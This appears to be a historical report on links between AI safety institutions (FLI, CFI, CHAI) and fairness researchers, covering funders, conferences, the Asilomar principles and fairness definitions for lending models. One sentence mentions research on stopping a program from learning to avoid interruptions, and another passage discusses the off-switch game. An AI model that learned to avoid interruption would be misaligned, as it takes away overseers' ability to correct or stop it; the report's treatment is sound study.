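Suppose an action is worth +10 to one person and −6 to another. The action goes ahead if the first person holds the switch and stops if the second does. If the robot adds the two values, it gets +4 and goes ahead, and the second person bears the loss. The off-switch game gives no basis for choosing among these arrangements. In the lender's case, the lender holds the switch, not the applicants. Correcting the errors for group B might bring in some good customers but cost more than they are worth. A program perfectly aligned with a lender who cared only about profit would then leave the errors uncorrected.

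CHAI's researchers could reply that *θ* need not be selfish, since a lender who cares about equal treatment would pass that concern on to the program. This is true, but the applicants' treatment would then depend on the lender's conscience, and anti-discrimination law exists partly because people did not want to rely on that. A better reply is that it makes sense to start with one human, because even this case is unsolved.

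The founders knew about the gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed a second human among the complications to study in future work on the off switch, and their paper on the original game mentioned groups of people with competing objectives. Open Philanthropy included "tradeoffs among humans" as a research topic in its description of the launch grant. Russell acknowledged at the launch that people's values vary widely and that a robot would have to deal with conflicting desires.

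Gates soon worked on some of this research with Dragan, Griffiths and Anant Sahai. They asked participants to settle a problem in which several people wanted different things, and hoped to turn the answers into a standard of "fair" reactions against which people could compare an AI's behaviour. The study's vocabulary was close to that of the fairness scholars, but it examined what ordinary people consider a fair compromise, and a majority's idea of fairness can itself be prejudiced.

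Critch took a more mathematical approach. From January 2017 he published on machines that serve several people at once, and in 2018 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) accepted a paper on the subject by Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell. They looked for Pareto optimal policies, under which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Such a policy avoids waste but can still be unfair. If a machine has ten units to share between two people, giving all ten to one of them is Pareto optimal.

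*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) later addressed the problem of lying. It considered a robot that watches several people work, infers what each wants and then tries to maximise the total benefit. People who know this have a reason to mislead it. In the example above, the second person could act as though the loss were −12, which would make the total negative and stop the action. Results from voting theory suggest such problems are hard to avoid. According to Gibbard's theorem, any fixed method of choosing among three or more outcomes either leaves the choice to one person or sometimes rewards people for acting strategically.

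That December, a follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020), *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, showed a way around the theorem. If people get a large enough share of their benefits from their own work, they lose more than they gain by misleading the robot, so their work shows what they really want. A person loses little by faking one hour of work if the robot then does a hundred, but would lose too much by faking it when doing half of all the work.

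This is an advance on a single human, but a fairness scholar would still object that maximising the total allows a small gain for each of the 900 reliable applicants in group A to outweigh a serious loss for the 100 in group B. The scholar would also object that the solution works best for people who can get much of what they want by their own efforts, which applicants who need a loan may be unable to do.

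## People and funders the three institutions shared by the end of 2016

By December 2016 FLI, CFI and CHAI had one leader in common, Stuart Russell, who directed CHAI, led CFI's Berkeley spoke, advised FLI and held one of its grants. Several other people had roles at two of the three institutions, and many more knew one another through CSER or FLI's San Juan conference.

### Ten people and their roles

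The table covers ten of the best-connected people. Each date shows when a source records the role, which may have begun earlier.

| Person | FLI | CFI | CHAI | CSER or FHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Grant of $342,727 (July 2015); adviser (2017) | Berkeley spoke leader (December 2015) | Director (August 2016) | CSER adviser (May 2014) |
| Nick Bostrom | Adviser (January 2015); grant of $1.5 million (July 2015) | Oxford spoke leader (December 2015) | – | FHI founder (2005) |
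| Adrian Weller | Grant of $50,000 (July 2015) | Project leader (October 2016) | – | – |
| Bart Selman | Conference organiser (January 2015); grant of $24,950 (July 2015) | – | Investigator (August 2016) | – |
| Michael Wellman | Grant of $200,000 (July 2015) | – | Investigator (August 2016) | – |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder and donor (2014) | – | – | CSER co-founder (2012) |
| Huw Price | Conference guest (January 2015) | Academic director (December 2015) | – | CSER co-founder (2012) |
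| Murray Shanahan | Conference guest (January 2015) | Imperial spoke leader (December 2015) | – | – |
| Martin Rees | Adviser (January 2015) | – | – | CSER co-founder (2012) |
| Stephen Hawking | Adviser (2015 and 2017) | Speaker at the launch (October 2016) | – | CSER adviser (May 2014) |

If only posts, advisory roles and grants count, five of the ten had ties to more than one institution. Russell had ties to all three, Bostrom and Weller to FLI and CFI, and Selman and Wellman to FLI and CHAI.

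The other five had a firm role at just one of the three institutions, not counting conference attendance or speeches, which are much weaker ties. But Tallinn, Price and Rees had founded CSER, which Hawking advised, so these four probably knew one another better than their roles at the newer institutions suggest. CSER still lists Rees and Tallinn as advisers.

The least certain entries are Bostrom's and Rees's advisory roles at FLI. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* listed both men on FLI's board in January 2015, but Wikipedia's description of the board in 2017 mentions neither. They may still have belonged to it, because the description names only eight of the fourteen members. Bostrom's grant connects him to FLI whether or not he was still on the board.

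Two people not listed in the table also linked the institutions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER, developed the CFI proposal and helped lead the policy centre that FLI funded. Andrew Critch, who took leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI, had already benefited from FLI funding. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) attributes two papers that Critch wrote or co-wrote to FLI's $250,000 grant to MIRI.

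### The flow of money

| From | To | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | FLI | $10 million (2015) | Research grants |
| Open Philanthropy | FLI | $1,186,000 (2015) | More grants in the first round |
| Open Philanthropy | FLI | $100,000 (2016) | General support |
| FLI | Russell | $342,727 (2015) | Research on value alignment |
| Leverhulme Trust | CFI | £10 million, about $15 million (2015) | Ten years of research at four universities |
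| Leverhulme Trust | Russell's group | About $1.5 million over ten years | Probably Berkeley's share of the CFI grant |
| Open Philanthropy | CHAI | $5,555,550 (2016) | Five years of research |

Adding these amounts would overstate the network's total funding, because some of the money appears twice. FLI, for example, paid Russell's grant out of what Musk and Open Philanthropy had given it.

Much of this began with Tallinn's money. He paid for the San Juan conference, which Open Philanthropy's staff attended. When Open Philanthropy later explained its $100,000 grant, it praised the "network, ability to execute, and values" FLI had shown in organising the event and credited the conference with helping FLI raise private money.

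FLI's plans for 2016 would cost at least $420,000 and included a news service, a campaign against nuclear weapons and another AI conference. Open Philanthropy thought FLI would probably raise most or all of this without its help. It expected the other donors to have values similar to its own, as effective altruists did.

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In September 2016, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk so far at around $7.5 million. That figure appears to include the CHAI grant, in which case about nine-tenths of the money had gone to FLI and CHAI. The article also partly credits FLI with persuading Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, to take AI risk seriously, and presents the CHAI grant as a result.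 That is plausible, but Open Philanthropy had also been talking to Russell directly.

The same article lists FLI and the Leverhulme Trust as funders of CHAI. Open Philanthropy more precisely described their money as support for Russell's own research and students. It also listed about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the American military, so Russell did not depend entirely on funders worried about AI.

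The Leverhulme money came to about $150,000 a year. FLI's grant added about $114,000 a year if Russell spread it over three years, the longest period FLI allowed. Open Philanthropy's launch grant then provided $1.11 million a year, more than four times as much as the other two combined.

### FLI's awards to leaders of CFI and CHAI

Russell, Selman, Wellman and Bostrom all won FLI awards in July 2015 and later led CFI or CHAI, or part of one of them. Together they received

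$342,727 + $24,950 + $200,000 + $1,500,000 = $2,067,677.

This is 31% of the $6,704,830 in awards listed in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report*, though the share depends heavily on who is counted.

| Awards counted | Amount | Share of all awards |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, Selman, Wellman and Bostrom | $2,067,677 | 31% |
| The same four and Weller | $2,117,677 | 32% |
| Russell, Selman and Wellman | $567,677 | 8% |
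| Russell | $342,727 | 5% |

Bostrom's grant makes up almost three-quarters of the four people's total, but it paid for the Strategic AI Research Centre, the separate Oxford and Cambridge policy centre, rather than CFI. Future of Life Institute staff credited the grant with two 2016 papers by FHI researchers. Bostrom's paper was about the risks and benefits of AI developers sharing their work openly. Stuart Armstrong's, written with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, was about how to stop a program from learning to avoid interruptions.

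FLI chose its winners five months before Cambridge announced CFI and almost fourteen months before CHAI opened. The awards therefore paid for individuals' research and could not have funded CHAI. Tallinn and Tegmark may have known about the CFI bid through CSER, but there is no evidence that this affected the awards.

Good connections did not guarantee a large grant either. Selman had helped organise the San Juan conference and contributed to the research priorities, but he received the second-smallest of the 37 grants.

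The overlap looks larger as a share of the people at CHAI and CFI. Three of CHAI's eight founding investigators had won FLI awards, as had three of the thirteen people with leading roles at CFI in 2016. FLI's money had let several of them start or continue work on AI safety before they took up their new posts, though FLI had not chosen them for those posts.

These figures are for grants awarded, not all of which FLI had paid yet. It spent 89% of its $2.9 million budget on research grants in 2015 and 84% of its $2.6 million budget in 2016. Those grants total about $4.8 million, or 71% of what it had awarded.

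### The organisers and funders of FAT/ML

FAT/ML had its own regular organisers. Seven people ran its first three workshops, according to NIPS for 2014, *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015) and *Call for Papers* (2016). The workshops led to a separate conference, now called FAccT, which first met in February 2018. Its committees probably did most of their work in 2017, so the table's last column shows roughly where the organisers were by then.

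| Organiser | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | First FAccT conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solon Barocas | Princeton | Princeton | Microsoft Research | Cornell |
| Moritz Hardt | IBM Research | IBM Research | Google | – |
| Sorelle Friedler | – | Haverford College | Haverford College | Haverford College |
| Joshua Kroll | – | Princeton | Cloudflare | Berkeley |
| Carlos Scheidegger | – | Arizona | – | Arizona |
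| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | – | Utah | Utah | Utah |
| Hanna Wallach | – | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | – |

None of the seven appears among the founders, known advisers, grant winners or leading researchers of FLI, CFI and CHAI in 2016. When the organisers of the 2016 workshop issued their call, the programme committee that reviewed the papers had thirteen members, and none of the seven was among them.

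The two groups had some employers in common. Hardt had moved to Google and Barocas to Microsoft, and senior researchers from both companies were on the committee for FLI's San Juan conference. By the time of the first FAccT conference, Barocas worked at the same university as Selman, and Kroll at the same one as Russell. But these companies and universities employ thousands of people, so this shows only that some members of the two groups could easily have met.

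Zoubin Ghahramani, later CFI's deputy director, helped organise a workshop on Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding good settings for a system from few trials. It was held on the same day and the same floor as the first FAT/ML workshop.

ACM FAccT's list for the first conference includes two people with ties to the AI safety institutions. Weller, one of the 46 members of the programme committee, had won an FLI grant and was running CFI's project on trust and transparency. Ryan Calo, a law professor, helped chair the papers on law, policy and social science. His tie was weaker, because he had only given an overview talk in San Juan. The list dates from more than a year after the end of 2016.

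FAT/ML's early funding is harder to trace because its organisers named no funder in their calls for papers. The workshops may have needed little money, since each ran alongside a larger event, and the organisers' employers presumably paid for much of their time. According to Haverford College, Friedler also had a fellowship in 2015–16 at Data & Society, a New York research institute, for work on preventing discrimination in machine learning.

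The first funder that CFI and FAT/ML are known to have shared was the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. In July 2017, Data & Society (2017) listed both among nine recipients of the fund's money. The fund had started that January with $27 million from the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation, LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta. That was about as much as the Leverhulme Trust's grant to CFI, Open Philanthropy's launch grant to CHAI and all of FLI's 2015 awards combined. Fairness scholars therefore had a large new source of money that did not depend on the AI safety donors.

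The MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* reports that, in the first awards, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab received $5.9 million between them, and the other seven recipients shared $1.7 million, an average of about $243,000. CFI's grant was for bringing together technical and legal work on interpretability, which new European data protection rules had made urgent, and FAT/ML's was for a conference. Because the grants funded separate projects, they do not show that the two groups worked together.

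ACM FAccT announced in January 2018 that the first FAccT conference also had support from the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai. Musk, Open Philanthropy and the Leverhulme Trust were not among its funders.

### Trust, information and exclusion

The shared names are good evidence that people in the AI safety network trusted one another. Open Philanthropy's staff already knew both FLI and Russell when they made their 2016 grants. A donor entering a new field has few ways to judge competence besides past work, so it is natural to return to people who have already done well.

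News of jobs spread the same way. When Ó hÉigeartaigh announced CFI on FLI's website, he told readers that FHI, CSER and MIRI were hiring too. A fairness scholar who did not follow FLI might have heard about the openings later or not at all, although CFI eventually advertised its jobs more widely.

The shared people and funders are not enough evidence that the three institutions followed a common plan. The Leverhulme Trust chose CFI in a competition open to every subject, and had no known part in Open Philanthropy's decisions. Open Philanthropy doubted that FLI's nuclear weapons campaign would change much, but still gave FLI general support. Much of the apparent unity comes from Russell, the only leader CFI and CHAI had in common.

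The overlap is even weaker evidence that anyone meant to keep fairness scholars out. FAT/ML was just as close-knit, with six of its seven organisers from 2015 returning in 2016, and nobody would conclude that they were trying to exclude Bostrom. Small fields often depend on a few people to do most of the organising. Tegmark wrote in FLI's report for 2016 that the "beneficial-AI community needs to extend into the social sciences", which suggests that he saw the network's narrowness as a problem to fix.

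A network can leave people out without anyone intending it. If donors fund people they know, and those people tell their friends about jobs and grants, outsiders have fewer chances to become known. Showing intent would require more direct evidence, such as a record of people opposing a fairness scholar's nomination for a post because of the scholar's subject.

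## Fairness scholars at the institutions' conferences, 2015 to 2018

Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan organised "Algorithms Among Us", a symposium on how machine learning affects society, at the NIPS conference in Montreal in December 2015. The first FAT/ML workshop had met at the same conference a year earlier. Conn (2015) announced in *NIPS Symposium 2015* that FLI was a co-sponsor and that the call for posters would go to its grant winners. Weller held one of those grants, and Shanahan had just become head of CFI's group at Imperial College London.

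### "Algorithms Among Us"

The programme, in CSER's *Algorithms Among Us*, had three panels.

| Panel | Moderator | Panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term issues | Osborne | Tom Dietterich, Ian Kerr (University of Ottawa), Erik Brynjolfsson, Finale Doshi-Velez (Harvard), Neil Lawrence (Sheffield), Cynthia Dwork (Microsoft) |
| Human-level AI: if, how and when? | Shanahan | Yann LeCun (Facebook), Andrew Ng (Baidu), Gary Marcus (New York University), Shane Legg, Dietterich |
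| What if we succeed? | Weller | LeCun, Ng, Nick Bostrom, Dwork, Percy Liang, Richard Mallah, Legg, Dietterich |

Dwork, who helped found the mathematical study of fairness, sat on two of the three. But the organisers had promised a focus on privacy, military robotics, employment and liability, and did not mention discrimination. Dwork had also co-invented differential privacy, so they may have wanted her as a privacy expert.

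According to Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, the speakers agreed most about jobs. Ng called unemployment the biggest challenge. LeCun pointed out that people had come through the job losses caused by the steam engine, but Brynjolfsson and Ng thought technology was now changing too fast for the comparison to hold. Kerr, a law professor, asked who is to blame when an AI system goes wrong, and who is to blame when someone ignores its advice and the advice turns out to be right.

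Ng compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, arguing that even the best forecasters cannot predict five years ahead. Shanahan answered that this uncertainty also means nobody can rule out human-level AI within twenty years. Legg recommended research on how to keep a system's goals stable, interrupt it and contain it.

The discussion came closest to the fairness scholars' work when it turned to interpretability, how well people can understand a system's decisions. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, Krakovna (2015) reports that LeCun valued interpretability mainly for making systems more robust, and thought better methods would make them more robust anyway. Liang replied that researchers need to explain to everyone else what their systems are doing. Dwork said they needed to define interpretability more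 clearly before they could conclude anything.

Neither Conn nor Krakovna records a remark about discrimination from Dwork or anyone else. Both worked for FLI and wrote short summaries of a six-hour event, so they may have left something out.

### The workshops of 2016

FLI's grant winners often met at events that year. The Future of Life Institute (2016) lists Stuart Russell, Vincent Conitzer, David Parkes, Liang, Stefano Ermon and Benjamin Rubinstein, who all had FLI grants, as the closing panel of a workshop on AI, ethics and safety in Phoenix on 13 February. Six days later, Max Tegmark and three others held a workshop at Harvard Law School. Bates writes in *Computers Gone Wild* that one of its four topics was algorithmic decision-making, "particularly in law".

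The workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" was held in New York on 23 June at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Jacob Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang and Weller, all FLI grant winners, organised it with Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. The call for papers (Steinhardt, 2016, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*) lists no sponsor, so the institutions' only known connection to the workshop is through its organisers.

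The organisers wanted papers on how a system can cope with unfamiliar cases, adapt to change and let people check that it still works. Their examples were driverless cars and surgical assistants, though a model that fails on a minority it has rarely seen would also have fitted the first topic. The next day, Rayid Ghani, who had been on the closing panel at the first FAT/ML workshop, helped run a different workshop on machine learning for social good (ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists both). CSER co-sponsored a second "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" workshop at NIPS that December. According to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, it had 29 papers on AI safety, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of CHAI was one of the organisers.

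### The symposium on machine learning and the law

CFI came much closer to the fairness scholars on 8 December 2016, when it helped pay for a NIPS symposium on machine learning and the law. Weller organised the event with Thomas Grant, Conrad McDonnell and Jat Singh. CSER's *NIPS 2016* lists CSER and the law firm Clifford Chance as the other sponsors.

The organisers listed four themes in their call for papers, NIPS (2016): fairness, privacy, liability and transparency. Their examples included bank loans and predictions of whether a prisoner will reoffend. They also reminded readers of a registration deadline on 6 October, so CFI had probably agreed to support the symposium before the centre opened on 19 October. This helps to date CFI's interest in fairness. The description of Weller's Trust and Transparency project didn't mention the subject, but Weller at least had it in mind from the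 beginning.

At least three of the speakers studied fairness. An attendee summarised their talks in detail (gcr (2017), in *NIPS ML in the Law symposium 2016 notes*).

Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania explained how a program can become unfair without any prejudice in its design. A lender learns whether people will repay only by lending to them, so if it rarely lends to one group, it collects little evidence that might change its view of that group. Roth also argued that making a program fairer usually makes it somewhat less accurate, and that mathematics cannot determine how much accuracy to give up.

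Krishna Gummadi distinguished three problems, which the made-up lender can illustrate:

- **Disparate treatment.** Two applicants who differ only in their group get different decisions.
- **Disparate impact.** The lender accepts a smaller share of one group than of the other. Strict equality would require P(accepted | group A) = P(accepted | group B). American law has used a looser rule of thumb. Under an 80% version, a lender that accepts 60% of group A would have to accept at least 48% of group B.
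- **Disparate mistreatment.** The model makes more mistakes about one group, as the lender's does about group B.

Ignoring an applicant's group prevents only the first problem. A program may correct the other two with less loss of accuracy if it uses the group, but then it treats otherwise identical people differently. The equality condition is also non-convex, so a program searching for the best model can get stuck on a worse one. Gummadi was looking for versions that are easier to solve.

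Sara Hajian advised computer scientists to start from lawyers' existing definitions instead of inventing their own. In the panel discussion, someone argued that people cannot contest a decision they cannot test, and that forcing companies to explain their decisions would make those decisions more reliable.

Specialists gave these talks about discrimination at an event that CFI had sponsored and one of its project leaders had organised. FLI had held nothing similar by then. However, the size of CFI's contribution is unknown, and the initiative seems to have come mostly from Weller.

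### The guests at Asilomar

FLI held its second large conference at Asilomar in California from 5 to 8 January 2017. Its grant winners had met there for two days beforehand to present their work. The sponsors were Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Alexander Tamas and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines.

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn 2017) lists 156 participants, almost twice as many as in San Juan. They included eight of the thirteen people who had led CFI in 2016 and four of CHAI's eight founding investigators.

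None of the seven people who organised the first three FAT/ML workshops was there, nor was anyone else mentioned in Cathy O'Neil's post about the first workshop on her blog, mathbabe. As with San Juan, the number alone proves little. But FLI chose its guests, and by 2017 FAT/ML's newness could no longer explain their absence.

FLI did invite other people who worked on the same problems. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and MIT and Meredith Whittaker of Google came. They had chaired the July 2016 meeting that the White House held with New York University, and later in 2017 they founded the AI Now Institute at the university to study AI's social effects. Anthony Romero, who ran the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), also came, as did the law professor Ryan Calo, who had attended the San Juan conference.

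Crawford sat on a panel about AI and law with Calo, the lawyer Matt Scherer, Kent Walker of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Romero was on a panel about policy, and Whittaker was not on the programme. Both panels were in the final morning's session, on how to make "legal systems, international treaties and algorithms" fairer and more ethical. The organisers had not raised that question about algorithms at their San Juan conference. This time they still gave far more time to very advanced AI, which filled both of Saturday's three-hour sessions.

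### The 23 principles

The conference is best known for the Asilomar AI Principles, which FLI drafted and the participants revised. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process:

1. FLI's organisers collected opinions from published reports on how to manage AI and condensed them into a list of principles.
2. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list substantially.
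3. Small groups discussed it at Asilomar, improved some principles, added others and sometimes produced several competing versions.
4. All the participants then said which versions they supported. FLI kept 23 principles, each with at least 90% support.

Eight of the 23, as they appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), touch on the fairness scholars' concerns.

| Subject | Principles | What they call for |
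|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 7 and 8 | People can find out why an AI system caused harm, and an expert can check its explanation of any part it plays in a court's decision |
| Responsibility | 9 | The builders of advanced AI share responsibility for its moral effects |
| Human rights | 11 | AI is compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| Privacy | 12 and 13 | People control the data they generate, and AI does not use personal data to curtail their liberty unreasonably |
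| Shared benefit | 14 and 15 | AI benefits as many people as possible, who share the wealth it creates |

None of the 23 principles mentions discrimination, bias, race or gender. The word "fair" appears once, in a research question under Principle 2 about making "our legal systems" fairer and more efficient. That question closely resembles the one for the final morning's session, but it doesn't include the word "algorithms".

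If the made-up lender wrongly refused someone, that person could still cite Principle 7 to ask for the reason, or Principle 11 if "rights" includes equal treatment. Principle 8 would not help, because it covers only courts.

The 90% rule may have kept some subjects out, but it probably does not explain why discrimination was left out. If all 156 participants voted, 16 objections were enough to defeat a principle, so Crawford, Whittaker, Calo and Romero could not pass or block one by themselves. It is unlikely that 16 people would have voted against a simple statement opposing discrimination. More likely, nobody proposed one, or the participants thought that "rights" already covered it. FLI's account does not list failed proposals.

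### Criticism of the principles

Bill Hibbard objected within weeks that Principles 7 and 8 were "much too narrow". In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he worried that advanced AI systems would act in ways too complex and subtle for people to notice, so he wanted transparency before any harm occurred. Such a rule would also help rejected borrowers, who may never learn that a lender treats their group worse.

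Dan Weld, a computer scientist who had signed the principles, was uneasy about Principle 19, which warns against assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do. Weld agreed with it as a scientist but thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and called this "a distraction" from bigger problems closer at hand. Fairness scholars later made a similar complaint, but Weld's examples of bigger problems were unemployment and terrorism.

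FLI published Weld's criticism alongside a reply of sorts from Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that safety researchers should prepare for the most capable AI possible, just as cryptographers prepare for the worst case. FLI answered more generally in its *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which described the principles as "material for vigorous discussion" and goals to aim for. After releasing the principles, FLI published articles on subjects including income inequality and privacy, and interviews with fifteen researchers, none of them Crawford or Whittaker.

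This is a reasonable defence of a first draft, but people soon treated the principles as more than a draft. By FLI's count, the principles have 5,720 signatures, and California's legislature endorsed them in August 2018.

### The first conference on AI, ethics and society

Two professional societies, AAAI and ACM, held their first conference on AI, ethics and society in New Orleans from 1 to 3 February 2018. More than 300 people registered, according to *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). The programme guide lists six sponsors, including FLI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and DeepMind's ethics group (AAAI/ACM, 2018).

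Members of all three institutions helped choose the papers. Huw Price of CFI was one of four programme chairs, and the 44 members of the programme committee included Russell, Bart Selman, FLI's Viktoriya Krakovna, and Stephen Cave, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen John of CFI. None of the seven FAT/ML organisers was on the committee or gave a talk. The first FAccT conference, held later the same month, may have kept them busy.

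Even so, discrimination had its own session, immediately after one on value alignment. In the value alignment session, Ryan Carey criticised CHAI's cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The four papers in the discrimination session were about measuring or reducing bias, for example in programs that classify text. Each session ended with a 20-minute panel of its own authors, so the timetable did not make specialists in the two subjects debate each other. Carol Rose of the ACLU gave an invited talk on civil rights.

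The organisers also paid for 20 of 65 student applicants to attend. The support was modest, but it went to young researchers with few other sources of money. Lily Hu presented a poster on justice, Rediet Abebe one on access to opportunity, and Sarah Tan one on detecting bias in models whose workings are hidden.

### A joint paper and a grant

Weller and Gummadi presented a paper in New Orleans, written with four colleagues, on finding social media news posts that people with different politics agree on. It was joint work with a fairness scholar, but it was not about discrimination. The two were already writing about fairness together by the end of 2016, so the law symposium may have resulted from their collaboration rather than caused it.

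There is no sign that any of these events led to a post for a fairness scholar at FLI, CFI or CHAI. The law symposium probably made CFI a more convincing applicant for its July 2017 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, because the grant was for work on interpretability, which had been much of the symposium's subject seven months earlier. Reid Hoffman, one of the fund's donors, had been at the Asilomar conference, but the fund started in the same month as the conference, so its backers must have planned it beforehand.

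## Research done with fairness scholars, 2016 to 2019

Adrian Weller and Krishna Gummadi wrote at least five papers on fairness together between 2016 and 2018. CFI helped fund their collaboration, which did more than any other known collaboration in these years to connect the three institutions with fairness scholars.

### Weller's move from FLI to CFI

FLI's 2015 grant to Weller was for a study of AI agents that police other agents, which had little to do with fairness. *AI Researcher Adrian Weller* (Kumar, 2016) describes the plan, which included asking whether the policing agents should set traps for misbehaving ones. It lists two workshops as results, and no papers on discrimination.

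Gummadi worked at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, which he wrote with Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and Weller, argued that fairness depends on how a decision is made as well as on who benefits from it. They presented the paper at the law symposium of 8 December 2016, according to the references in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018). Weller gave the University of Cambridge as his only affiliation. CFI had opened seven weeks before the symposium, so the collaboration probably began without its help.

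Weller started to credit CFI in 2017. He thanked the Leverhulme Trust "via the CFI" in four papers:

- *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017)
- *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017)
- *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018)
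- *Blind Justice* (2018)

He also listed CFI as one of three affiliations on *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a 2018 conference paper he wrote with Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and others.

All four papers also acknowledge the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to *Adrian Weller*, a short World Economic Forum biography, Weller leads work on "Fairness, Transparency and Privacy" at the Turing Institute and on "Trust and Transparency" at CFI. Fairness was therefore officially part of his Turing role rather than his CFI role. CFI clearly supported the research, but it is unclear how much of it CFI paid for.

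Weller was still running CFI's trust project in October 2018, when he gave a public lecture on the subject (Weller (2018), in *2018 Elson Ethics Lecture Trust Transparency and AI*). CFI later made him its programme director for trust and society.

### Fairness as what each group would prefer

Zafar and colleagues, including Gummadi and Weller, thought that meeting existing definitions of fairness reduced accuracy too much. Most of these definitions require parity in treatment (a lender ignores an applicant's group), parity in impact (the lender accepts the same share of applicants from every group) or both.

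They illustrated the drawback with an invented case in which one fact about loan applicants predicts well for women and a different fact predicts well for men. The most accurate single model relies on the first fact and rejects every man. If the lender must also accept equal shares of men and women, the best single model meets that requirement by rejecting women who deserved to be accepted. A separate model for each group would be more accurate and would accept more people from both groups.

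Separate models sound like discrimination, so Zafar and colleagues looked for conditions that would make them acceptable. They borrowed an idea from economics, where a division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Let *B*<sub>A</sub>(*θ*) be the share of group A that a model *θ* accepts, and let *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub> be the models for groups A and B. The lender offers preferred treatment if neither group would do better under the other group's model:

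*B*<sub>A</sub>(*θ*<sub>A</sub>) ≥ *B*<sub>A</sub>(*θ*<sub>B</sub>) and *B*<sub>B</sub>(*θ*<sub>B</sub>) ≥ *B*<sub>B</sub>(*θ*<sub>A</sub>).

It offers preferred impact if both groups do at least as well as they would under a model *θ*′ that accepts equal shares of each:

*B*<sub>A</sub>(*θ*<sub>A</sub>) ≥ *B*<sub>A</sub>(*θ*′) and *B*<sub>B</sub>(*θ*<sub>B</sub>) ≥ *B*<sub>B</sub>(*θ*′).

Suppose a lender's models would accept these shares of applicants (the figures are made up):

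| Group | Under A's model | Under B's model | Under the equal-shares model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 45% | 55% | 50% |

Group A prefers its own model (70% against 60%), and so does group B (55% against 45%). Both also do better than the 50% they would get under equal shares. The lender therefore meets both conditions, although its acceptance rate is 15 percentage points higher for group A than for group B.

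A model that ignores group membership always meets the preferred treatment condition, because no group has a different model that another could prefer. A model that gives groups equal shares also meets the preferred impact condition. The new conditions therefore permit every model that the old ones did, and others, so in theory the best model under them is at least as accurate.

Zafar and colleagues first tested this on 20,000 artificial cases. With no fairness condition, their models were right 87% of the time. Requiring parity in both treatment and impact reduced accuracy to 57%. Accuracy was 76% under preferred impact and 87% under preferred treatment.

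Preferred treatment achieved this by changing very little. It accepted 20% of one group and 84% of the other, compared with 16% and 85% without the condition. Neither group would gain by swapping models, but the 80% rule of thumb would require the lender to accept at least 67% of the first group. Few people worried about unequal outcomes would call the 20% and 84% rates fair. Preferred impact offers more protection because it guarantees each group at least what equality would have given it.

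They then used three real data sets:

- COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended within two years
- Adult, which records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year
- New York police records of whether pedestrians whom officers had stopped were carrying illegal weapons.

Models that had to meet preferred treatment were again about as accurate as models with no fairness condition. Models that had to meet preferred impact were more accurate than parity models on all three datasets, with the largest gain on the police records. But models that had to meet both new conditions were slightly less accurate than parity models on the Adult data, which in theory would not happen with the best possible model. Zafar and colleagues suspected that splitting the data by group had left each model with too few examples to learn from.

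Accuracy on the police records can also mislead. Without a fairness condition, the models treated Black pedestrians more favourably than white ones, because officers had found weapons on a larger share of the white people they stopped. This may be because officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence. A model that fits such records well may reflect police behaviour as much as who carries weapons.

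Other fairness researchers took up the idea. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) describes the work of Zafar and colleagues as the closest to its own, but applies envy-freeness to individuals and adds mathematical guarantees. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) combines preferences with Cynthia Dwork's rule of treating similar people similarly. It objects that group conditions protect only the average member, so a lender could meet them and still treat some people in the group very badly. Zafar and colleagues had acknowledged this problem and accepted that parity is sometimes the right goal.

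### A survey and an encryption method

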